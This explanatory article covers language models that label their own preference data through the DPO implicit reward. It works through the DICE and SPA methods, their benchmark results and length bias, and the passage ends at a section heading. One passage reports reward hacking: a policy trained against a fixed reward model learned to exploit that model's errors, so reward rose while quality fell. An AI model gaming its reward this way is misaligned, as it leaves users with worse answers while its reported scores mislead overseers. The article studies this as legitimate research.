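# Language models that label their own preference data: implicit-reward self-training loops and their dependence on the labelling model

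## How a model can score its own answers and retrain on them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked which answer they prefer. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Anyone with both the trained model and the model it started from can then compute a number for any answer. Under the theory behind DPO, this number is a reward, an estimate of how much people would like the answer, and researchers call it the implicit reward.

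In 2024 several groups generated new answers from a trained model, ranked them by the model's own implicit reward, trained the model on the ranking, and repeated the process with the resulting model. Once started, this loop needs no labels from people or a second model. Researchers disagree about whether it can keep improving a model or mostly trains it on its own mistakes, and much depends on how good the labelling model was at the start. Most of the experiments used models of 2 to 14 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now out of date, though the mechanics are less so.

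### From demonstrations to preferences

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The sum of the logarithms of those probabilities is the answer's log-probability, a negative number that tends to get more negative as the answer gets longer. Researchers who treat a model as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x call the model being trained the "policy".

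A model pretrained only on raw text follows instructions poorly. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers and training raises the probability of those answers. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair stores one such judgement as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

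Learning from pairs takes an assumption about where preferences come from. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that only the difference in reward matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

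The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this formula to fit a separate reward model to the pairs. It then trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from a reference model π₀, a frozen earlier copy that has usually been through SFT only:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately and prevents it from producing only a few high-scoring replies.

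### Where the implicit reward comes from

The objective above has an exact solution. For a single prompt, maximising it amounts to minimising the average, over the policy's answers, of

log π(y | x) − log( π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) )

The expression inside the second logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum over all possible answers, written Z(x), repairs that. The quantity to minimise then becomes the KL divergence between the policy and the repaired distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence reaches zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

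π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model, boost each answer according to its reward, and rescale. This is hard to use as a recipe, because Z(x) sums over every answer the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

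The intractable term is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference between two rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) )

The implicit reward of an answer is easy to compute. It is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The margin of a pair is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, and the DPO loss for that pair is −log σ(margin). Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this approach with simpler implementation and steadier training.

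Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, and small when the chosen answer is already well ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make a model degenerate into repeating words.

The cancellation works only between answers to the same prompt. Adding any prompt-specific constant to the reward leaves the preferences unchanged, so the training data can't determine that constant. If an answer about tax law has an implicit reward of 1.0 and an answer about gardening has 0.3, we can't tell from those scores which answer is better.

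For any two models that give every answer some probability, their log-ratio defines a reward for which the first model is the optimal policy. This is true even if the first model is badly trained, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the reward tracks what people want. That depends on the preference pairs, how well training fitted them, and how closely the answers being scored resemble the answers in those pairs.

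### One round

Rafailov and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether "self-labeling from the DPO policy" could make use of prompts that have no preference labels. The loop is an attempt to do this. Its standard form starts with one ordinary run of DPO on seed data (a set of human-labelled preference pairs), followed by rounds of self-labelling and retraining.

1. Take a batch of unlabelled prompts and sample several answers to each from the current checkpoint, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
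2. Compute the log-probability of every answer under the checkpoint and under the reference model, subtract, and multiply by β. This takes one pass through each model per answer, and neither model has to generate any text.
3. Make the highest-scoring answer to each prompt the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. This ranking is the self-label, or pseudo-label.
4. Filter the pairs: drop or soften the ones whose labels look doubtful, or correct the scores for a known bias, such as a taste for long answers.
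5. Run DPO on what remains, starting from the current checkpoint.
6. Save the result as the new checkpoint. It generates and labels the data for the next round.

The last step distinguishes the loop from ordinary training on synthetic data because the labeller changes every round in response to its own labels.

A small example shows what the score measures. Suppose β = 0.1 and the checkpoint has generated three answers to one prompt.

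| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −120 | −130 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Second | −95 | −98 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Third | −150 | −152 | 2 | 0.2 |

The first answer is labelled as chosen and the third as rejected. The margin between them is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so by the model's estimate people would prefer the first answer to the third 69% of the time.

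The second answer does not win, even though the policy gives it by far the highest probability, because the implicit reward measures only how much preference training changed an answer's probability. Training made the first answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely, but the second only about 20 times more likely. A labeller that used log-probability alone would have picked the second answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, studies that simpler labeller, so its conclusions may not apply to the implicit reward.

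The figure of 69% also depends on β. With β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities give a margin of 4.0 and an implied preference of 98%. The gap is smaller in practice, because a model trained with the higher β would normally have moved less from its reference. Any filter that uses the model's implied confidence therefore depends on a value the developer chose. The ranking doesn't depend on β, because multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

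Most of that confidence is lost in retraining. Developers often reset the reference model to the current checkpoint before they run DPO. The policy and the reference are then identical at the first step, so every implicit reward and every margin starts at zero. If the label records only that the first answer beat the third, the margin of 0.8 from the labelling step is not used, and a pair with a margin of 0.1 initially has the same weight in the update.

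Resetting the reference can also have the same effect as lowering β. Suppose a round of training recovers the implicit reward perfectly and optimises it against the new reference π₁. The resulting policy is proportional to π₁ · (π₁/π₀), which is the policy the original training would have reached with β cut in half. In this idealised case, the round adds no information about human preferences and only pushes the model further in the direction the seed data had already set. Any other effect has to come from the new prompts, from training on answers closer to what the model now generates, or from the way the network generalises.

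### Choices that differ between implementations

Three methods from 2024 recur in the debate: DICE (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*), SPA (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *Spread Preference Annotation*), and a consistency-based method (Wang, He and colleagues, *CREAM*). All three use the implicit reward to label preference data, but they differ in the details.

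| Method | Answers per prompt | Reference model for scoring | Labels | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | The preceding checkpoint | Hard | Preference pairs, mixed into later rounds too |
| Kim and colleagues | 2 | The original SFT model | Hard, but softened for the least confident 10% | Preference pairs, at the start only |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | The initial model | Soft, by agreement between successive checkpoints | Written demonstrations, at the start only |

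Sampling more answers widens the gap between the best and the worst, which should make the label easier to get right. It also gives scoring errors more chances to affect the label, since the top answer out of sixteen may rank first because its score is too high.

What the score measures depends on the reference model. If the reference is a fixed early model, the implicit reward reflects all the changes training has made since then. If it is the preceding checkpoint, the reward reflects only the latest round, which after the first round means only what the model learned from its own labels and any human data the developer mixed in. Wang and colleagues have no preference pairs at the start, so their first implicit reward comes from the change made by supervised fine-tuning. That reward is algebraically valid, but it isn't based on any human comparisons.

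Hard labels treat every ranking as certain, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With a soft label that puts 90% on one answer and 10% on the other, the loss reaches its minimum at a margin of about 2.2, where the implied preference is exactly 90%, and a larger margin raises the loss. Mixing in human-labelled pairs addresses the same concern by keeping some labels in every round that the model did not make.

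### Ancestors of the loop

Training a model on its own labels is an old technique in image classification. Lee's *Pseudo-Label*, which won second prize in a challenge at a 2013 machine-learning workshop, describes the simplest form. The network classifies an unlabelled picture, then trains as if the class with the highest output were the correct one. Many related methods followed, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) includes among them any algorithm that turns model outputs into labels for unlabelled samples and then trains on those labels. A common version, described in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023), keeps only the most confident predictions and trains on them in the next iteration. This is the same loop as the one described above, except that it doesn't involve sampling answers.

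Research on classifiers also identified the main danger, confirmation bias. If a network mislabels a fox as a dog and then trains on that label, it becomes more confident in the mistake. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) found that this limited naive pseudo-labelling, because the network fitted its own prediction errors. The paper reduced the problem with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and so makes the network less overconfident. With that change, pseudo-labelling achieved the best results at the time. Unlike a classifier, which labels existing images, a language model in the loop also produces the answers it labels, so an error in one round can shift both the answers and their labels in the next.

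Repeated rounds of DPO first relied on outside labels. In iterative DPO, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, an external reward model labels the policy's new answers as preferred or rejected. The reward model stays fixed as the policy changes.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model score its own answers instead of using a separate reward model. They argued that a frozen reward model limits how much the policy can improve, and that a model which judges its own answers might get better at judging as it gets better at answering. They used prompted judging, also known as LLM-as-a-judge, with a written instruction to grade each answer out of five, giving one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 grading examples filtered to agree with human rankings. Then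 they sampled four answers per new prompt, averaged three grades for each answer, paired the best with the worst, and discarded ties. The first DPO round used 3,964 such pairs and the second 6,942.

The model's agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7% over two rounds of self-training. But agreement was 65.1% before the grading examples were added, so most of the improvement came from data that people had ranked, and self-training added three points. The model's judgments were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Yuan and colleagues tried a differently worded five-point prompt on the model without grading examples, agreement dropped from 65.1% to 26.6%.

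The implicit reward needs no grading prompt, and it rarely produces ties because it is a continuous number. Another reason to use it, according to Wang and colleagues, is that models of around 7 billion parameters follow grading instructions too poorly to judge well. However, an implicit reward has no written criteria that developers can edit, as they can with a rubric.

Both kinds of self-label rank low among the signals a model might learn from. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks those signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's intrinsic assessment of itself. It observes that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest with the signals at the top of this ranking and weakens further down.

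### The two benchmarks

Most results on these loops are scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 general instructions. The tested model answers each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Yuan and colleagues reported win rates of 9.94% for their model before any self-training, 15.38% after one DPO round and 20.44% after two.

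Over the same rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and judges of this kind tend to favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression model to estimate what the result would be if length played no role. On the leaderboard that Chen and colleagues reproduce, this correction nearly doubles the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, from a raw win rate of 15.76% to 30.18%. Yuan and colleagues used raw win rates when they counted that model among those they had beaten.

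AlpacaEval 2 can show that a strong judge model prefers one checkpoint's answers to another's. There is some reason to trust such judges. In the summary comparison for which Rafailov and colleagues gathered the most human votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Small differences in score mean little, because a win rate near 20% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points if each of the 805 comparisons were an independent win or loss. A rising score also cannot show that the self-labels were correct, since a model may win more often by picking up a tone or layout that the judge favours. A gain on general instructions doesn't imply a gain on every kind of task, either. Yuan and colleagues' model improved in most categories but hardly at all in mathematics and logical reasoning.

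RewardBench tests the labeller instead. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one known to be better, and the score is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. Because an implicit reward is a reward model, the benchmark can be run on any checkpoint in the loop to show whether its ranking ability improves or declines from round to round. However, the benchmark's pairs are fixed and come from elsewhere, while a checkpoint in the loop has to rank its own samples, which are often similar in quality and style. The RewardBench score may therefore overstate or understate how well the checkpoint ranks them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also report accuracy on self-generated answers with known correct rankings.

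## The case that a model's own reward can keep improving it

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. The answers in those pairs often come from other models, and they resemble the policy's own answers less and less as training changes it. Supporters of the self-labelling loop expect a model to learn more from answers it has just generated. They also argue that the labeller should change along with the policy, because a frozen reward model ends up scoring answers unlike any it learned from. There is strong evidence for using fresh answers, but the evidence for letting the policy label them comes mostly from two projects, DICE and SPA, and depends a lot on details such as how the scoring method handles long answers.

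### Fresh answers

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the two answers in it. Suppose a model answers some prompt with a good answer 20% of the time, bad answer A 30% of the time and bad answer B 50% of the time. The dataset contains only the comparison between the good answer and A. Training can bring the loss close to zero by making A very rare. If A's probability is split between the other two answers in proportion to their original probabilities, the model gives the good answer 29% of the time and B 71% of the time. More passes over the dataset won't fix this, because B isn't in it.

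If a model often generates a bad answer, training on its own samples lets it compare that answer with the good one and learn to avoid it. This works only if the label is right. If the labeller ranks the bad answer higher, the same step teaches the model to avoid the good one. Chen and colleagues make the general version of this argument in an appendix, where they define the best answer by people's true reward and so assume correct labels.

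Training on newly sampled answers can improve a model even when nobody supplies new preference judgements. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems and full-size language models. Some methods sampled answers from the current policy and scored them with a reward model trained on the same fixed preference data that the other methods used. The methods that sampled generally did better. Sampling helped most when the reference model rarely produced the best answers. The fixed data could be enough when the reference model already gave good answers often.

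Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the effect of freshness more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users, using a separate reward model to rank the answers. They varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated those answers. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.3% before training. It rose to 53.2% when the starting model generated all the answers, 81.6% when they updated the generator every 10 steps, and 83.1% when they updated it every step. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave lower scores in much the same order. The stale answers also came from the model itself, so a difference in whose answers were used can't explain the extra 30 points.

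The loop refreshes its generator far less often than this, every 300 steps in DICE. On the chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues found that even 100 steps between refreshes made training too unstable with their settings. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step. So a loop with long rounds probably gets some of the benefit, but it's hard to say how much.

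There is also a theoretical explanation for why the advantage can be so large. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (a different group from SPA's), describe each answer by a list of numerical features. A policy has good coverage if its answers vary along every feature on which the target policy's answers vary. Formally, the coverage constant C is the smallest number for which

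V(π*) ≤ C · V(π)

where V is the covariance matrix of the features, π* is the target and π is the policy that generates the answers. In their setting, a learner that only sees answers from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² labelled pairs in the worst case to get within a distance ε of the target. A learner that keeps sampling from its latest policy needs on the order of C · log(1/ε). Each update brings the policy closer to the target, and a closer policy generates more informative pairs for the next update. For ε = 0.01, the factors that multiply C are 10,000 and about 4.6.

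The proof assumes that an outside source labels the pairs according to the true preferences. It therefore supports iterative DPO with a good external labeller but doesn't cover a model that labels its own answers.

Fresh answers aren't always better, either. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either each model's own answers or static ones from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. PairRM, an external reward model, labelled both kinds. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points.

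| Model | Round 1: static | Round 1: own | Round 2 after static: static | Round 2 after static: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | +12.65 | +5.58 | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.16 | −1.60 | +0.47 | −1.05 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been extensively trained, gained more from its own answers from the start. Zephyr did so only after a round of static data. Phi-2 did no better with its own answers after either SFT or the static round, though its changes are small enough to be noise. Sun and colleagues explain that a model that hasn't yet learned the preferences benefits from diverse answers, while one that has learned them benefits from high-quality answers. The Zephyr result fits the design of DICE, which begins only after a normal DPO run on static data.

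### A labeller that changes with the policy

In all of these experiments, something other than the policy supplied the labels, so supporters of the loop need a further argument for having the policy do it. Their main one is that a frozen labeller becomes less reliable as the policy trains against it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against a fixed reward model. Between training steps 150 and 450, the average reward rose from 51 to 70, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval 2. The policy had learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking.

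The implicit reward changes with the policy, but it doesn't necessarily become more accurate, and a policy can presumably exploit errors in its own reward too.

Yuan and colleagues expected a model's judging to improve along with its answers, though they thought the effect would level off in practice. Their reasoning depends on the model getting better at following written grading instructions, so it doesn't apply to the implicit reward. Kim and colleagues make a more modest claim for the implicit reward, that a labeller built from the current policy is less affected by distribution shift, the growing difference between the answers it scores and the ones it learned from.

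Researchers disagree about whether the implicit reward labels a model's own answers better than a separate model does. Chen and colleagues found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than two separate reward models did, while *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found a separate preference model more accurate.

### DICE: best and worst of sixteen

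Chen and colleagues presented DICE at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025. The method starts with a model already trained with DPO and follows the standard loop. In round t, the latest checkpoint, πₜ₋₁, generates 16 answers per prompt, and the best and worst form a training pair. The reference for scoring is the checkpoint before it, πₜ₋₂, or the SFT model in the first round. The DPO update starts from πₜ₋₁ and also uses it as the reference. Chen and colleagues add two refinements to this loop.

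1. They subtract a penalty for length from the implicit reward: r(x, y) = β log( πₜ₋₁(y | x) / πₜ₋₂(y | x) ) − α|y|, where |y| is the number of characters. They pick the α that makes the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers as close to zero as possible.
2. They replace a share γ of the new pairs with pairs from the original preference data.

Each round used 9,600 pairs in 300 steps of 32 pairs, so the model saw each pair once. Every round used the same prompts, drawn from a sample of about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

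Without the length penalty, the chosen answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Training on such pairs teaches a model to write longer answers, and the next round can make them longer still. Annotators' preference for long answers, which Chen and colleagues suggest is the source of the bias, can't be the whole explanation, because their own plot of the UltraFeedback pairs shows almost no length difference.

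The arithmetic of the implicit reward also gives a reason to expect the bias. An answer's reward is a sum with one term per token, each proportional to the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. When the policy generates the answer, the expected value of each log-ratio is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. So the score tends to grow with length even when the longer answer is no better.

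Gradient methods can't find the best α, because a small change in α either leaves a pair unchanged or swaps in a different answer, so the average length difference changes in jumps. Chen and colleagues instead used a search that tries a value, measures the resulting length difference and picks the next value to try. Each trial takes little compute because it only re-ranks answers whose scores and lengths they already have. For Zephyr, the search found α = 0.023, which brought the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21. This approach needs no benchmark, but it assumes that better answers aren't longer on average, which will be wrong for some kinds of prompt.

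**Replay**, which mixes old data with new, is a standard way in continual learning to keep a network from forgetting what it learned before. In DICE, the old pairs have more reliable labels, but other models wrote the answers. The new pairs contain the model's own answers, with noisier labels. Chen and colleagues hoped that a mixture would balance reliable labels with answers from the model itself.

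They describe the old pairs as human preference data, as do Kim and colleagues, who used the same dataset for SPA, but the UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These grades are a reasonable stand-in for human opinion, because a reward model trained only on them agreed with people on an average of 66.8% of pairs across four human-labelled datasets. Still, the supposedly human knowledge in these loops is mostly GPT-4's, and a GPT-4 model is also the judge on AlpacaEval 2.

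### What DICE achieved

Chen and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta, a 2023 chat model built on Mistral 7B. Both had been through DPO on UltraFeedback. Zephyr started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.69% and Llama with 18.20%.

| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.40 | 4.96 | 20.22 | 21.04 |
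| The same, with the reference reset each round | 13.40 | 4.58 | 22.29 | 22.50 |
| Prompted judging by the model itself | 15.36 | 14.14 | 20.30 | 21.80 |
| DICE | 19.03 | 20.71 | 25.08 | 27.55 |

DICE added 8.02 points for Zephyr and 9.35 for Llama, well beyond the sampling error of about 1.4 points. Extra training on the old pairs doesn't explain these gains. It helped Llama somewhat, but a second round left Zephyr well below its starting score, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stale data and overfitting. Fresh answers alone don't explain the gains either, because the prompted-judging runs also used fresh answers. The comparison is a little unfair to prompted judging, because Yuan and colleagues first trained their model on grading examples, but Chen and colleagues used theirs as a judge without that training. Chen and colleagues also suspect that whole-number grades from 0 to 5 are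 too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

Because GPT-4 labelled the original data and a GPT-4 model judged the results, part of the gain could be a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. Chen and colleagues also tested the models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, with a Mistral model as the judge. Over two rounds, Zephyr's score rose from 10.17% to 18.45% and Llama's from 22.32% to 39.13%. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from matching GPT-4's preferences, although judge models from different companies may well share some preferences. For the related method of Yuan and colleagues, human annotators made blind comparisons on 50 instructions and preferred later checkpoints to the SFT model by growing margins, but the annotators were the researchers themselves.

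Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model beat Google's Gemini Pro, which scored 24.38%, but these scores are now far below those of newer models. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 59.39% before training against an external reward model and 80.90% after.

### How much each part of DICE matters

Chen and colleagues varied the length penalty and the share of replayed pairs for Zephyr. These are the results after one round.

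| Replayed share | α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.92 | 19.08 | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.03 | 17.67 | 1,848 |
| Half | 0.046 | 14.91 | 10.80 | 1,185 |

The loop with neither refinement (first row) scored 13.32%, barely above the starting score of 12.69% and below the 15.36% from prompted judging. Adding the length penalty raised the score to 18.88%, so almost all of Zephyr's first-round gain depended on correcting for length. Doubling the penalty erased most of the gain because the answers became very short.

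Correcting the labels also worked better than adding a length penalty to the DPO loss. When Chen and colleagues used the uncorrected pairs with that penalty, their best result was 16.30%.

The case for replay is weaker. The next table gives the best length-controlled win rate over two rounds for each share of replayed pairs.

| Replayed share | Zephyr | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88 | 26.93 |
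| 0.1 | not tested | 27.55 |
| 0.25 | 17.87 | 24.78 |
| 0.5 | 20.71 | 23.59 |
| 0.75 | 16.90 | 22.57 |
| 1 | 13.40 | 22.50 |

Zephyr did best with half old and half new pairs. But it did worse with a quarter old pairs than with none, which suggests that noise accounts for some of the pattern. Llama did best with one-tenth old pairs, but only by 0.6 points over none. Chen and colleagues think that a stronger model generates better pairs and so depends less on the old ones.

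Replay may matter more for the second round than for the first. Without it, Zephyr scored 18.88% after one round and did no better after the second. With half the pairs replayed, the second round added 1.7 points. That is a small difference to draw conclusions from, but here the model kept improving only when some of the labels came from outside.

Chen and colleagues chose β and the replay share using AlpacaEval 2, so their scores on it are somewhat inflated. They checked the replay share by choosing it on one benchmark and testing it on the other. The same shares scored highest for both models, although on Arena-Hard the lead over no replay was within the margin of error for Zephyr, and Llama showed no lead. They tuned β for the baselines in the same way.

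Three preference-training methods other than DPO also did better on Zephyr with the first-round DICE data than with the original pairs alone. IPO went from 14.83% to 18.51%, while KTO improved by only about one point. Chen and colleagues then tried using Zephyr's implicit reward directly in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new answers throughout training. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.69% to 13.32%, and the raw win rate fell. They say more tuning might help, but the result is another sign that fresh answers and an implicit reward don't guarantee a large improvement by themselves.

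### SPA: stretching 2,000 labelled pairs

DICE examines how much more a model can improve after ordinary preference training, while Kim and colleagues tested whether the loop can replace most of the labels. They trained an SFT version of Mistral 7B with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3% of the dataset. From the rest they kept only the prompts, which they split into non-overlapping sets of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for three rounds.

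In each round, the latest checkpoint generates two answers to every prompt, and the answer with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen one. Scoring always uses the initial SFT model as the reference, so the score includes what the model learned from the 2,000 labelled pairs. The DPO update uses the latest checkpoint as its reference, as in DICE.

SPA keeps all the pairs but softens the labels it treats as least reliable. During training, it computes the margin by which the current model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one, and compares it with the margins of the 50 most recent examples. If a pair falls in the bottom 10%, its label gives 90% weight to the chosen answer and 10% to the rejected one. The softening starts only after a fifth of the training steps, which makes sense because every margin is zero at the beginning.

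Kim and colleagues saw a problem with this check, which is that the model in training is a slightly changed copy of the one that made the labels. They wanted a more independent opinion and approximated one by extrapolation. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. SPA combines the logits of the current model and the reference:

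h̃ = (1 + λ) · h_current − λ · h_reference

With λ = 1/2, this extends the change training has made so far by half. The result approximates a model with stronger preference training and requires no extra passes through either network. Kim and colleagues used λ = 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds.

How independent is this second opinion? Converting the new logits to probabilities gives, for each token,

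log( π̃ / π_reference ) = (1 + λ) · log( π_current / π_reference ) − log Z

where Z is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Without the last term, every margin would simply be 1 + λ times as large, and the same pairs would end up in the bottom 10%. So any difference in which pairs SPA softens has to come from the Z terms. The extrapolated model adds no outside information about which answers people prefer.

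### SPA's results and what produced them

The next table shows the main results after three rounds, along with runs that leave out parts of the method or use a different labeller. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.58 | 4.72 | 6.34 |
| DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
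| Plus three rounds of self-labelled data | 14.41 | 19.91 | 6.86 |
| Plus softened labels | 14.70 | 19.94 | 7.09 |
| Plus extrapolated logits (full SPA) | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |
| Iterative DPO with PairRM labels | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| Iterative DPO with prompted judging | 9.28 | 9.18 | 6.67 |
| DPO on all UltraFeedback pairs | 11.75 | 10.03 | 6.87 |

Full SPA gained 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate over DPO on the seed data. The new answers with their plain, noisy self-labels account for 5.4 of those points, softening the labels for 0.3, and extrapolating the logits for 0.7. The last two gains are each smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points, and the version without extrapolation did best on MT-Bench. These results don't support Kim and colleagues' claim that refining the labels is a crucial factor.

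SPA also beat the model that used about 30 times as many GPT-4 labels, 15.39% to 11.75%. The fully labelled model had a single DPO run on static answers, while SPA had three rounds of fresh ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of labels with the effect of freshness. Extra labels can still help, since SPA did better with more seed data in a separate test.

The method would appeal to a small lab partly because it needs little computing time. Generating, labelling and training took five to six hours per 10,000 prompts on four A6000 graphics cards, so all three rounds would take about a day and a half.

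SPA's best evidence for a labeller that changes with the policy is its comparison with PairRM. PairRM had been trained on about 500,000 preference pairs, but a model with 2,000 still finished 3.5 points ahead of it. The gap was small after the first round and wider after the second. Distribution shift would produce this pattern, and Kim and colleagues offer that explanation as a conjecture.

Another of their experiments makes this less clear. They trained SPA's first-round checkpoint, which had a length-controlled win rate of 10.57%, for one more round with different labellers and no softening. The win rate rose to 15.08% with the implicit reward and to 13.57% with PairRM. The 1.5-point difference could be sampling error. PairRM was still a useful labeller at that stage, since its labels added 3 points on answers from a checkpoint that had been trained without it. Measuring PairRM's accuracy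 on the answers from each round would test the conjecture directly.

Updating the labeller also made little difference to prompted judging. In the main comparison, the judge was a fixed SFT model further trained on the seed pairs. When Kim and colleagues instead built the second-round judge from the latest checkpoint, the length-controlled win rate was 9.74%, against 9.49% with the fixed judge. So the implicit reward's advantage over prompted judging probably comes more from how it scores answers than from being updated each round.

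The average length of SPA's answers grew from 901 characters for the SFT model to 1,802 after DPO and 2,749 after two rounds of self-labelling, even though Kim and colleagues capped the training answers at 300 tokens. Subtracting a length penalty from the score, much as DICE does, reduced the average after two rounds to 2,448 characters, but it also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%. In DICE, the penalty was the most valuable part of the method. One likely reason for the difference is that DICE picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers, which exaggerates any bias in the score, while SPA chooses between only two.

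SPA's gains were smaller on other models and tasks. Compared with DPO on the same seed data, it raised the length-controlled win rate of Phi-2 from 7.02% to 9.10%, Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.17% to 25.03% and Phi-3-14B from 27.70% to 28.77%. The gains for the two larger models are no bigger than the sampling error. Llama's raw win rate rose from 25.39% to 34.84%, but most of that gain disappears after controlling for length. Both larger models had already had thorough instruction training before SPA, which may have left less for the loop to add. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model hardly improved at coding and got worse at mathematics.

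### Limits that the DICE researchers report

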